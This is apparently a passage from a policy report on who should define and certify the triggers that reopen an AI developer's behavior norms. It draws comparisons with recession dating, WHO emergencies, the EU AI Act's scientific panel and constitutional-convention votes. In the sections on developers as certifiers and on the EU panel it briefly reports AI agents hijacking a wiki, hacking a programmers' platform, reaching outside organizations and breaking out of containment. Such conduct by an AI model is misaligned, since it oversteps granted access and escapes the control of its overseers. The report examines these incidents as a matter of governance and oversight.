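Bentham's footnote and the history of same-sex marriage both support the claim that argument triggers open reviews before public opinion changes, whereas opinion triggers respond only after it has changed. The journalist Andrew Sullivan made a widely read case for same-sex marriage in an American magazine in 1989. The 8-point opinion trigger discussed earlier, applied to Gallup's polls, would have opened its first review ten years after his article, and a majority first supported same-sex marriage in 2011.

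These examples are misleading on their own, because people remember the arguments that won and that they now agree with. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 and argued that society should encourage some people to have children and discourage others. His ideas spread, and in 1907 Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilization law. American states went on to sterilize more than 60,000 people. Galton's terrible argument would also have triggered an early review, so the fact that an argument comes before public opinion doesn't show whether it is right.

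Public opinion sometimes changes before moral arguments do. The jump in Americans' concern about AI in 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT. Most of the people who became more concerned had probably seen or heard what the technology could do, and few can have been responding to a new moral argument. A developer that tracked only new moral arguments would have missed the change.

A petition can reveal a concern years before average national opinion shifts, but it is weak evidence that it ever will. The Swiss political scientist Hans-Peter Schaub told the Financial Times that other countries might treat Swiss initiatives as an early warning system, because immigration and relations with the EU came up in Switzerland before they dominated politics elsewhere. Organizers collect signatures before they have a majority, and most never get one, as the 203 rejected initiatives show.

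The claim holds best for the timing of a review. An argument trigger can open a review before anyone could measure a change in opinion, provided that the certifier does not ask whether the argument is popular or likely to win. But the committee members who then judge the argument share most of the assumptions of their time, so a developer that rejects a new argument should keep it on record for the next committee. Parliament considered bills on cruelty to animals for more than two decades before it passed one.

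## Who should define the triggers and certify that one has been met?

A certifier who likes the present norm can decide that a seemingly new argument is an old one, or that a poll's wording explains its result. Either decision might be correct, so outsiders would find it hard to tell a careful certifier from a biased one. It therefore matters who writes the trigger, who collects the evidence, and who certifies that the trigger has been met.

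### Four separate jobs

A trigger rule creates four jobs. In the invented case of imitating the dead, they would look like this:

| Job | In the invented case |
|---|---|
| Defining the trigger | Choosing the poll question, the 62% baseline and the 8-point threshold |
| Measuring | Running the poll every quarter |
| Certifying | Declaring that support has shifted by 8 points in two polls in a row |
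| Conducting the review | Hearing the arguments and deciding whether to keep the consent requirement |

A party that both defines a trigger and certifies whether it has been met can leave the definition vague, then choose the interpretation that avoids a review. American agencies have much of this freedom when they decide which of their rules have a "significant" effect on small businesses. A party that both measures and certifies can keep a trigger from being met without falsifying anything, by skipping a poll that the trigger depends on.

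Having the same party certify a trigger and conduct the review causes a different problem. Certifying the trigger commits that party to doing the review, which gives it a reason to refuse, and it may start judging the norm when it should only judge whether a review is due. Letting one party both define a trigger and take the measurements does less harm, since a pollster who helps word a question usually improves it.

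Developers already have to divide some responsibilities in a similar way. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign four tasks for managing large-scale risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. But the same company employs everyone who does these tasks, so the division is more likely to catch an engineer's mistake than to stop management from avoiding an awkward question.

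### The developer as its own certifier

Suppose the consent requirement protects the developer from lawsuits, and support for it falls to 53% in two polls. A developer that certifies its own triggers could say that a recent news story had distorted the answers and that it would wait for better data, then say the same after the next poll. The EPA did something similar when it refused to judge whether greenhouse gases were dangerous, because a finding of danger would have required it to act.

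Even an honest developer can fail to notice an incident. In 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, outside researchers discovered this before OpenAI or the EU's AI Office did. The EU's reporting duty depends on the developer noticing the incident. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter to EU leaders with the broader complaint that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, which the letter says the EU should be able to verify.

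The developer can reasonably reply that it knows how many bereaved users the assistant has refused, and whether next month's voice model will make imitation much easier. It can also act within days, while an outside certifier might still be arranging access. Much of the evidence is confidential, and people who tell an assistant about a dead husband don't expect strangers to read the conversation.

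These are strong reasons for the developer to do much of the measuring and to be free to open a review whenever it sees a need, but they only weakly support letting it declare that a trigger has *not* been met. National polls and petitions involve few company secrets, so an outsider can check them just as well. It would be reasonable to let the developer declare on its own that a trigger has been met, but to require someone else to confirm any finding that it has not.

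For triggers that depend on internal evidence, such as a new capability, the outsider would still need the developer's cooperation. If the developer concealed evidence, employees could report it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the EU had launched a tool for whistleblowers alongside its new enforcement powers.

### Recessions by committee and by formula

An outside certifier can apply a formula or use its judgment. American economists have tried both for recessions.

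The official dates come from a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization. The committee looks for a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. It considers employment, income, spending and production, and it follows no fixed formula. These are its last four announcements that a recession had begun:

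| Economy peaked | Committee announced it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| July 1990 | April 1991 | 9 months |
| March 2001 | November 2001 | 8 months |
| December 2007 | December 2008 | 12 months |
| February 2020 | June 2020 | 4 months |

The committee announced the start of the 1990 and 2020 recessions after they had ended, according to its own later dating, and announced the start of the 2001 recession in the month it ended. In 2008, it announced that a recession had begun 11 weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. The committee waits on purpose because statisticians revise their figures and it does not want to change a date afterward. This delay suits a historical record but would be a problem for a trigger, because a review that opens a year late leaves the old norm in force for that year.

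In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a formula for sending money to households automatically when a recession starts. It signals a recession when the three-month average unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its lowest level of the previous year. With the figures available at the time, it would have signaled a recession in the spring of 2008, more than six months before the committee's announcement. But Sahm designed the rule after that recession, so this is weaker evidence for the rule than a correct prediction would have been.

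The rule faced a harder test on August 2, 2024, when new figures put the rise at 0.53 points. Sahm herself doubted that a recession had begun. Unemployment had risen partly because jobs were scarcer, but also because more people, including recent immigrants, were looking for work. The economy kept growing for the rest of the year. If Congress had adopted her plan, the formula would have triggered the payments despite her doubts.

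A false alarm of this kind would do much less harm with a behavior norm, because the developer would hold one unnecessary review and could then keep the norm. A fast formula that is sometimes wrong therefore suits norm reviews better than it suits stimulus payments.

### Health emergencies and pandemic bonds

The World Health Organization (WHO) relies on judgment to decide when to declare an international health emergency. Its Director-General can declare one after hearing from a committee of outside experts. The committee met on January 22 and 23, 2020, to discuss the new coronavirus in China, and its members were divided. Several thought it was too early to declare an emergency, in part because the only choice was between a full emergency and none. The committee met again on January 30 and advised a declaration, which the Director-General made the same day.

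In that week the number of confirmed cases rose from 581 to 7,818. At the first meeting the experts had no evidence that the virus was passing between people outside China, and by the second they had reports of it from several countries. Nobody can say how much an earlier declaration would have helped, since many governments did little even after the actual one. A week's delay would hardly matter for a norm, so the more useful lesson is that an all-or-nothing decision makes people hesitate. Certifiers may hesitate less if their declaration only opens a review, because that is a smaller step than declaring a global emergency.

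The WHO also separates advice from certification. In July 2022, nine members of its mpox committee opposed declaring an emergency and six supported it, but the Director-General declared one. Giving one person the final say can end a deadlock, but experts who are overruled may feel that their advice was pointless.

The World Bank tried to remove judgment altogether. In 2017 it sold $320 million of "pandemic bonds". If an outbreak met certain conditions, some or all of the buyers' money would go to poor countries instead of being repaid. For a coronavirus, at least 12 weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak, at least 20 people had to die in a second country, and cases had to be growing fast enough. An outside firm, AIR Worldwide, did the calculations.

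AIR confirmed in mid-April 2020 that COVID-19 had met the conditions, 11 weeks after the WHO's declaration. By then the world had more than two million confirmed cases. The bonds and some related contracts then released about $196 million for 64 countries, roughly $3 million each. An earlier Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds paid nothing because no second country reached 20 deaths.

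AIR was independent and seems to have applied the formula correctly, but the trigger was poorly defined, and no certifier could have corrected that. The World Bank had to offer terms that investors would accept, and investors wanted precise conditions that an outbreak would rarely meet. A developer that writes its own triggers has a similar interest in precise conditions that are rarely met, so it should not write them alone.

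For behavior norms, formulas work best where people agree on what to count, such as verified signatures or answers to a fixed poll question. Deciding whether a moral argument is new takes judgment. A developer could also use a formula with a one-way exception. The certifier could open a review even if the formula had not been met, which might have helped in the Congo, but could not refuse one when it had. In a case like Sahm's in 2024, this would cause an unnecessary review, which is acceptable because the rule prevents the certifier from making excuses to avoid a review.

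### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Act created the closest existing equivalent of an outside certifier for AI, a scientific panel. The European Commission announced the panel's 60 experts in a press release of June 1, 2026, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. The Commission says most of them work at universities and the rest come from independent research, civil society or organizations linked to the public sector. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh from Ireland, and the members include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

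The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" only if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk (both grounds are reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*).

The first ground calls for judgment, but the second is partly a formula because the Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. An alert must also name a contact at the company, describe the facts and give reasons.

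The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. A majority of all the members must vote for the alert. With 60 members, this means at least 31, and the rule makes an abstention count the same as a vote against.
2. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide what to do.
3. It may ask the company for information, evaluate the model or request measures such as new safeguards. If it decides to do none of these, it closes the alert.

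The AI Office therefore has to make a decision about the alert, but it does not have to act. It can also postpone the deadline by asking for more information, because the alert does not count as complete until that information arrives. If the AI Office refuses to obtain company data for the panel, it has to give the panel its reasons, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert.

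The panel had apparently not issued an alert by late November 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, dated November 25, describes the panel's work without mentioning one. An alert could have gone unpublished, because the regulation lists the panel's opinions and recommendations, but not its alerts, among the documents the secretariat must publish.

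Two disclosures in July could have prompted an alert. OpenAI reported that its models had hacked into a platform for programmers during security tests, and Anthropic reported that its models had gained access to three outside organizations. The Commission used its own powers without waiting for an alert. By September it had sent questionnaires to dozens of companies, mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

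After a special meeting on October 9, the panel contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had broken out of containment. So far the panel has advised a regulator that was already willing to act, so nobody has yet seen what happens when the panel wants action and the regulator doesn't.

The panel also shows that a trigger can exist without anyone to certify that it has been met. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts for a year from August 2025, before it received its full investigative powers. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

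An AI norm would need a different trigger, since a change in public values is not a risk in the Act's sense. Some of the panel's rules would still work well. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they publish their interests. They are less independent of the regulator. The Commission chooses them, the AI Office helps run their secretariat, and the regulation provides pay only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Members who prepared an alert on their own initiative would apparently be unpaid. A developer that sets up its own panel should pay members for work they initiate, because it most needs outsiders for that work.

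### Five possible certifiers

Five kinds of certifier are plausible for behavior norms, and none of them is good at everything:

| Certifier | Independence from the developer | Access to evidence | Speed | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None | Full | Days | Low |
| Regulator | High, but politicians may interfere | Good where the law allows | Weeks or months | Varies by country |
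| Court | High | Good once a case begins | Months or years | High on law, lower on values |
| Independent evaluator | Depends on who pays | By contract | Weeks | Low on values |
| Citizens' panel | High if chosen by lot | Only what others provide | Weeks if it already exists | High |

A regulator's access depends heavily on its legal powers. In May, *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (Landauro, 2026) reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to any discussion of access. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quoted a Commission spokesman who said the EU would get access to Anthropic's Mythos model "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August. A regulator also needs staff, and the 38 people the AI Office was adding to monitor companies from several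 continents would have little time for the consent requirement.

It is less clear that a regulator should certify changes in values. Beltoft and colleagues say companies design their models for use everywhere, which makes them "fully accountable nowhere". If a French regulator declared that opinion had shifted, Brazilian users of the same model might ask why French opinion should count.

The First Amendment is also an obstacle in the United States. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) argues that it protects the more expressive parts of a model specification. Courts would probably strike down a law that made companies certify their models as "non-biased" by a government benchmark, but uphold one that required factual disclosures, such as publishing the specification.

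By the same reasoning, Congress could more safely require developers to publish their triggers and poll results than let an official decide what a norm should say. Requiring developers to hold a review, without controlling its outcome, would be riskier than the first but safer than the second. McMullan and Frazier add that the government has more freedom as a customer, so an agency could perhaps refuse to buy from developers that never review their norms.

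Courts are independent, but they can act only when someone with a right to sue brings a case. McMullan and Frazier observe that no independent body currently settles disputes about what an AI constitution means. A developer could create a right to sue by contract and name an arbitrator to hear the claims. This would work best for simple questions, such as whether the developer answered a petition within 30 days.

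Independent evaluators, the firms and institutes that test AI models, have technical skill and can sign confidentiality agreements. But an evaluator that wants another contract from a developer has a reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis. The companies that issued mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them, and the agencies gave their top rating to many securities that later failed. A group of AI developers could reduce this pressure by paying into a common fund and assigning evaluators by lot. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop the AI Office held on this subject.

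A citizens' panel has the best claim to speak for the public, but how much say the public gets depends on the panel's powers. Beltoft and colleagues use a scale of citizen participation that the planner Sherry Arnstein published in 1969. At the bottom, officials consult people only to make a finished decision look fair; in the middle, officials listen but need not act; at the top, citizens share or hold power. A panel that advises the developer on whether a trigger has been met belongs in the middle, while one whose vote opens the review is near the top. Giving developers seats on the panel would be risky. Honest developers kept harmful provisions out of the simulated AI constitution, but less honest ones could use the same influence to keep a question from being reopened.

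Who should certify a trigger depends on the kind of evidence involved. An independent polling firm can certify a shift in opinion. A citizens' panel, with a few staff to search the record of earlier reviews, could decide whether an argument is new and would require a change if it were sound. An evaluator is better placed to judge whether a new capability has made a norm matter more in practice. With this division, the developer has to organize and fund several bodies, and a small company might manage only one.

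### Three certifiers and their mistakes

If there are several certifiers, someone must decide how many have to agree. Suppose three certifiers each consider every norm once a year and make mistakes independently of one another. Suppose each misses 30% of real changes and raises a false alarm for 5% of the norms where nothing has changed.

If any one certifier can open a review, a change goes unnoticed only when all three miss it. The probability is *0.3³*, or 2.7%. But the chance of at least one false alarm rises to *1 − 0.95³*, or 14.3%. If two certifiers must agree, a change goes unnoticed when at least two of them miss it:

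*3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%*

The same calculation with 5% in place of 30% gives a false alarm rate of 0.7%.

These percentages are easier to compare for the developer with 200 norms, of which five have really become doubtful:

| Who can open a review | Changes missed | False alarms | Doubtful norms found, out of 5 | Unnecessary reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single certifier | 30% | 5% | 3.5 | 10 |
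| Any one of three | 2.7% | 14.3% | 4.9 | 28 |
| Any two of three | 21.6% | 0.7% | 3.9 | 1 |
| All three together | 65.7% | 0.01% | 1.7 | Almost none |

Requiring two of three certifiers to agree finds more doubtful norms than relying on a single certifier, and causes fewer unnecessary reviews. Letting any one of the three open a review finds about one more doubtful norm a year than requiring two, but causes about 26 more unnecessary reviews. This is worthwhile only if overlooking a doubtful norm for a year is at least as bad as holding 28 unnecessary reviews. That probably isn't true of a norm about the tone of jokes, but it might be true of a root rule that no user can override. A developer could therefore let any one certifier open a review of its root rules and require two for its guidelines.

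The certifiers' mistakes will not be fully independent, because they read the same newspapers and may rely on the same poll. Suppose that for half of the norms all three use identical evidence and so make identical mistakes. The two-of-three rule would then miss 25.8% of changes, and its false alarm rate would quadruple to 2.9%. If they used identical evidence for every norm, three certifiers would be no better than one. Giving the certifiers different evidence may therefore help more than adding a fourth. One could watch polls, another petitions and a third published arguments.

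The voting rule also determines how easily someone can prevent a review. If any one of three certifiers can open a review, an interested company has to win over all three to prevent it. If two must agree, it has to win over two, and if the decision must be unanimous, it needs only one. The EU panel's rule for issuing an alert is fairly demanding by this standard, because 30 of the 60 experts can block an alert by doing nothing. Only 20 members are needed to request a company's data.

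### When the definitions themselves become outdated

A well-designed trigger can stop working after a few years. Sahm's half-point threshold fitted decades of recessions until the labor force began to change in an unusual way. The EU adopted the AI Act only in 2024, but it may already have a similar problem. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

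Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI's duty to report covered its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for programmers, but may not cover future incidents. The poll in the invented case could have a similar gap. It asks whether "an assistant" may imitate the dead, so if families later buy household robots that talk in a grandfather's voice, the answers may no longer show what people think about the robots they use.

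Someone has to review the triggers too. If a second trigger determines when to do this, someone has to define that trigger and certify that it has been met, which raises the same problem again.

It is also unclear who had the right to define the first triggers. Beltoft and colleagues, citing the political theorist Jon Elster, call this the bootstrapping problem, because the authority that would make a founding process legitimate cannot exist before the founding. The Philadelphia convention of 1787 is an example. Congress had asked the delegates only to revise the Articles of Confederation, which could not change without the consent of all 13 states. The delegates instead wrote a new constitution and decided that approval by nine states would be enough to bring it into force.

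Beltoft and colleagues don't think this makes such projects worthless, but they ask designers to be honest about who is designing, by what mandate and with what accountability. A developer could publish the names of the people who wrote its triggers and the options they rejected. If they chose an 8-point threshold because a 5-point one would have caused too many reviews, critics could then dispute that judgment.

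A fixed date for reviewing the triggers solves the first of these problems, because nobody has to certify that a date has arrived. The EU's scientific panel, for example, must review its own procedures at least every two years, but it needs the agreement of the secretariat that the AI Office helps to run.

For behavior norms, a newly drawn citizens' panel could review the triggers every two years. It would examine which triggers had been met, which had come close, which petitions or arguments the certifiers had turned down, and which changes had been discovered another way. If a scheduled poll of bereaved families had found a shift that met no trigger, the panel would have good reason to change the definition.

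This only partly answers Elster's problem. The people who wrote the first triggers would still have lacked a mandate, but others with a better claim to one could confirm or replace their choices. The developer would probably still pick the first date and decide how to select the first panel. Those choices matter less than deciding what counts as evidence, and outsiders can judge them more easily.

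Reviewing the triggers also gives the developer a chance to weaken them. If support had fallen to 55%, one point short of triggering a review, the developer might propose raising the threshold from an 8-point drop to a 12-point drop. The US Constitution addresses a similar temptation by delaying any change in the pay of members of Congress until after the next election. A developer could likewise promise not to apply a new definition until after its next review of the norm. If support then fell to 54%, the old threshold would still apply and the developer would have to hold the review.

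## How can dates and triggers be combined in one rule?

A developer that reviews its triggers on a fixed date already combines dates and triggers. It can also write a rule for each norm that sets triggers and a backstop date, when the norm will be reviewed even if no trigger has occurred. The hardest part is deciding whether an early review should postpone the next scheduled one.

### Clauses that restart the clock

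Montana's constitution combines a date and triggers in one sentence. Under its section on *Periodic submission*, once the state has asked voters whether to hold a constitutional convention, it must ask them again in the twentieth year after that, unless the question has been put to them sooner. A two-thirds vote of the legislature or a citizens' petition can put it to them early, according to Ballotpedia's *State constitutional conventions*.

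Hawaii's legislators can ask voters at any election whether to hold a constitutional convention. If nine years pass without a vote on the question, the lieutenant governor must put it on the next general election ballot, according to the clause reproduced in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Constitutional Convention*.

In both states, an early vote restarts the waiting period before the next automatic vote, because people who answered the question last year don't need to answer it again this year. Snider's 2014 survey found that eight of the fourteen states with automatic convention votes count the years from an earlier event, while the other six use fixed dates.

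New York's constitution requires a vote on whether to hold a constitutional convention in 1957 and every twentieth year after that, and lets the legislature call extra votes, according to the New York State Senate's *Future constitutional conventions* (2014). Legislators called an extra vote in 1965, and 53.4% of voters approved a convention, according to concon.info. The convention finished its work in 1967, but the state still held its scheduled vote in 1977, when 59.7% voted no. Under Montana's rule, which counts twenty years from the last vote, the next vote would have come in 1985. The Rockefeller Institute's *The Citizens’ Guide to the Constitutional Convention* notes that of the four votes from 1957 to 1997, only the extra one succeeded. Fixed dates therefore led to at most one unnecessary vote in New York.

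With a restarting clock, a token early review can postpone a serious one. Suppose reformers in Hawaii are preparing for the automatic vote due in November 2028. In spring 2027, before they have raised any money, the legislature puts the question to voters at a special election, and the voters say no. The nine years then run until spring 2036, and the next automatic vote takes place that November, eight years later than the reformers had planned.

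Hawaii has restarted its clock early at least once, apparently to settle a disputed result rather than as a trick. After courts decided that blank ballots had defeated the 1996 convention question, the state asked again in 1998, and 59% voted no, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2008), a guide for Hawaii's voters. The extra vote moved the next automatic one from 2006 to 2008.

Snider's survey lists several abuses of convention votes, such as skipping them, but not holding a token early vote to restart the clock. Legislators who oppose a convention have good reason to avoid this tactic, because voters might approve the convention. An AI developer would not face that risk if its own committee conducted the review. The committee could meet for an hour, keep the norm and delay the next scheduled review by several years. A clock that restarts after an early review is therefore more dangerous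 for AI norms than the American record suggests.

### The parts of a combined rule

A complete rule has several parts besides the date and the triggers. Each part prevents one kind of failure but makes another more likely:

| Part | Failure it prevents | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|
| List of triggers | Disputes over what counts as evidence | Missed changes of a kind that nobody listed |
| Confirmation period | Reviews caused by one odd poll or a brief outcry | Delay when the change is real and urgent |
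| Deadline for an answer | Petitions that nobody answers | Hasty refusals |
| Backstop date | Norms that stay closed because no trigger is met | Reviews held only to meet the date |
| Restarting clock | Two reviews of one norm in quick succession | Token reviews that postpone serious ones |
| Minimum interval | A campaign that forces review after review | No remedy soon after a bad decision |
| Capacity limit | A queue that delays every case | A permanent excuse for waiting |

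The US Endangered Species Act has most of these parts. Under the regulation in eCFR's *Periodic review*, officials must review every protected species at least once every five years, and they may do so at any time because of a petition or other data. The U.S. Code's *Determination of endangered species and threatened species* sets out what happens when somebody petitions to add a species to the list or remove one:

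1. Officials decide whether the petition contains enough information to suggest that the change may be justified. They have 90 days, "to the maximum extent practicable".
2. If it does, they study the species and answer within 12 months of receiving the petition.
3. They can answer that the change is unjustified, that it is justified, or that it is justified but has to wait because of other pending cases.

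When officials postpone a petition, it counts as a new petition from that day, so they must decide again within a year. They must also be making good progress on the other cases, and the petitioner can challenge a refusal or a postponement in court. A developer could handle postponed cases the same way, because this allows for limited staff time but requires staff to justify the delay every year.

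Greenwald, Kemppinen and colleagues (2026) report in *How many species in the United States warrant consideration* that American officials frequently take a decade or more to make decisions due within two years. The researchers work for the Center for Biological Diversity, which files many of these petitions and so has a stake in the issue. In 2010 the center petitioned for 404 species at once, although the government has listed an average of only 32 a year since 1973. Officials found that 374 of the 404 deserved a closer look. Fifteen years later, 159 of the 404 were still waiting for a decision.

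The center itself withdrew 139 species, for reasons such as researchers finding more populations or less danger than expected. Many weak cases had therefore passed the easy first test, although the petition also prompted the research that revealed their weakness. The questions were mostly factual, unlike disputes over AI norms, but a queue forms in the same way. A developer could require a separate petition for each norm, so that nobody could challenge all 200 with one document.

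The developer also has to set a review schedule that its staff can keep up with. Reviewing 200 norms every four years means 50 scheduled reviews a year. If a committee can manage 60, it has room for ten triggered reviews. A scandal that affected 30 norms would take up that spare capacity for three years, and staff would be tempted to cancel scheduled reviews to make space. They would probably cancel reviews of norms that matter to few people. The developer could prevent this by reserving most of the committee's time for scheduled reviews and hiring temporary help after a scandal.

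The Endangered Species Act also addresses the delay that a confirmation period causes. In an emergency, officials can protect a species immediately, but the protection expires after 240 days unless they complete the ordinary procedure. If fraudsters began to exploit imitations of the dead, a developer could likewise tighten its norm the same day, and the change would lapse unless a review confirmed it. Because the developer could act immediately, it would have no reason to skip the confirmation that protects it from false alarms.

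Tennessee's constitution sets a minimum interval of six years between constitutional conventions. Six years would be far too long for an AI norm, because one bad decision could affect several generations of models. A one-year interval with an exception for new evidence would stop a campaign from reopening a norm just by repeating the same arguments.

### The invented norm over 72 months

The norm on imitating the dead can show how different rules would work. The developer has just reviewed the norm, and support for it is at 62%. The trigger, as described earlier, is a shift of 8 points in two quarterly polls in a row. Scheduled reviews come every four years. For simplicity, the example assumes that the polls have no error, every review happens as soon as it is due, and the committee keeps the norm each time.

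Three things happen over the next six years:

- In month 14, newspapers report that the assistant refused to imitate a dead mother for her six-year-old because she had never signed a consent form. Support falls by 12 points to 50% and stays there.
- In month 30, the religious minority petitions for a review but doesn't collect enough signatures.
- From month 36, support falls by another 2 points a year.

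The table compares four rules. The last column averages the gap since the last review in the same way as the earlier random-walk model.

| Rule | Reviews | Wait after the scandal | Minority's wait after its petition | Root-mean-square gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates alone | Month 48 | 34 months | 18 months | 8.6 points |
| Triggers alone | Month 18 | 4 months | More than 42 months | 3.7 points |
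| Combined, clock restarts | Months 18 and 66 | 4 months | 36 months | 3.4 points |
| Combined, dates stay fixed | Months 18 and 48 | 4 months | 18 months | 3.2 points |

With dates alone, the developer waits almost three years after the scandal to reconsider the norm. With triggers, the poll in month 15 shows the fall and the poll in month 18 confirms it. The slow decline that starts in month 36 reaches only 6 points by month 72, too little to trigger a review. At that pace, the next review under triggers alone would open in month 87, nearly five years after the minority's petition.

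If a triggered review restarts the clock, the combined rule makes the minority wait twice as long as dates alone would. The scandal suddenly concerned the majority and led to a review in month 18, a year before the minority petitioned. That review moved the next date from month 48 to month 66, so the minority would wait 36 months after its petition instead of 18. The committee had probably spent the earlier review on bereaved children, who had nothing to do with the minority's argument that nobody should imitate the dead.

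Keeping the dates fixed avoids this without adding a review in these 72 months, since both combined rules produce two. Over a longer period, fixed dates would usually mean more reviews. The average gap is almost the same under the two combined rules as under triggers alone, because nearly all the improvement comes from the review in month 18. The backstop date matters mainly to the minority, whose views barely affect national support. A developer that judged its rules only by the average gap might conclude that it didn't need the date.

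The restarting clock also allows the token review. If any review restarted the clock, the developer could hold a brief one in month 65 without hearing the minority, and the next scheduled review would be in month 113, almost seven years after the minority's petition.

A scheduled review can be wasteful if a triggered review has just taken place. A compromise is to let a triggered review postpone the next scheduled date by up to a year while all later dates stay the same. In the example, the scheduled review would move from month 48 to month 60, and the minority would wait 30 months. Reviews that the developer chose to open would not postpone the date, so the developer could not use a token review to delay a scheduled one. The developer could also keep petitions that fall short of the threshold and require the committee to answer them at the next review of any kind.

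### Different rules for different norms

Deciding whether every norm should follow the same review rule is similar to a choice engineers face when they maintain many identical parts. Under a policy called block replacement, they replace each part when it fails and replace all the parts at regular intervals, including those they replaced recently. This combines a trigger with fixed dates, because a part's failure doesn't change when the next full replacement happens.

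Ganesaraman and Kulkarni (2026), in *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling*, explain that the main advantage of replacing all parts at a fixed interval is simplicity, because the operator has to choose only the interval. They compared this with a policy that also considers each part's age when deciding when to replace them all. That policy did up to 50% better, but it quickly becomes impossible to compute as the number of parts grows. Ten parts with eleven possible ages each already have about 26 billion combinations of ages.

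They also found that an operator who uses a long interval and records when each part failed can work out what any shorter interval would have cost, but not how parts would have lasted beyond the interval used. A developer that starts with four-year intervals and records when each norm first drew serious objections could similarly estimate what a two-year schedule would have caught. But a worn-out part eventually breaks, whereas an outdated norm may cause no visible failure, so the developer's records would make long intervals look better than they are.

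Sorting norms into a few classes is a reasonable compromise between one rule for all 200 norms and a separate rule for each. The following intervals are only suggestions:

| | Style default | Contested social norm | Safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | How long answers should be | Imitating the dead | Refusing to help make biological weapons |
| What can open an early review | Users' complaints and staff judgment | Polls, petitions, new arguments and new capabilities | Incidents and new capabilities |
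| Scheduled review | Every two years, in one batch | Every four years, on fixed dates | Every year |
| Condition for a change | None | Published reasons | Two reviews in a row must agree before the norm is weaker |

Style defaults need the least protection, since a user who wants shorter answers can ask for them. A developer can change such a norm whenever its staff see a problem, and the scheduled review only has to catch outdated guidance, such as guidance written for models that nobody uses anymore. Petitions and citizens' panels would waste effort here.

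Contested social norms need the full combined rule because no experiment can settle the disagreements about them, and those who lose the argument often can't override the norm.

Developers should not reopen safety limits under pressure. During a war, a government might demand that a developer relax its limit on weapons, or a competitor might attract customers with a less cautious model. Such pressure tends to be strongest when the people deciding have the least time to think. Polls and petitions should therefore not trigger an early review of a safety limit, but new evidence of danger should, as it does for risk frameworks under the EU's Code of Practice. When such evidence appears, the developer should be able to tighten the limit immediately.

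Some American states schedule automatic votes on whether to hold a constitutional convention but also let legislators call the vote early, with thresholds that vary by state. According to Ballotpedia, New Hampshire and Rhode Island require a simple majority of legislators, while Montana and Ohio require two thirds. Kentucky has no automatic vote, and its legislators must approve the question in two successive sessions. The condition that two reviews in a row must agree before a safety limit is weakened works in the same way, since political pressure would have to last a year to succeed.

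But safety limits can also be wrong. A limit on biological weapons might stop a model from answering ordinary questions about vaccines, and the researchers it obstructs need some way to object. The yearly review date gives them one. It makes sense to review the norms with the fewest triggers most often, because their critics have no other way to open a review.

The developer could also avoid reviews by classifying an awkward norm as a safety limit, which would shield it from petitions. For instance, the consent requirement prevents some fraud, so a developer could call it a safety measure to avoid reviewing it. The list of safety limits should therefore be short and public, and somebody other than the developer should have to approve each addition. A citizens' panel that already reviews the triggers every two years could do this too.

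### Does frequent reopening make norms unreliable?

Some people will object that nobody can rely on a norm that is always up for debate. A company that builds a grief counseling service on the assistant needs to know whether the consent requirement will still apply next year. A family might also want to know that nobody will imitate their father, and a promise that lasts only until the next review may not reassure them much.

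Every review creates a risk of error, even though a review need not change the text. Suppose a committee reviewing a sound norm has a 5% chance of wrongly dropping it, independently at each review. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one such mistake is 23% with a review every four years (*1 − 0.95⁵*) and 64% with a review every year (*1 − 0.95²⁰*).

Frequent reviews also correct mistakes sooner. A norm that the committee wrongly drops stays out of force for four years under the longer schedule but for only one year under the shorter one. The expected time without the norm is the same in both cases:

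*5 reviews × 5% × 4 years = 20 reviews × 5% × 1 year = 1 year*

More frequent reviews change a norm more often without leaving it out of force for longer overall. This is tolerable for most norms, but much less so for a limit on biological weapons, because one year without the limit could be enough for a disaster that no later review could undo. If each review has a 5% chance of wrongly dropping the limit, and the developer drops it only when two reviews agree, the chance that a given pair both make the mistake falls to 0.25%, assuming their errors are independent. The true figure would be higher because real committees often share members and assumptions.

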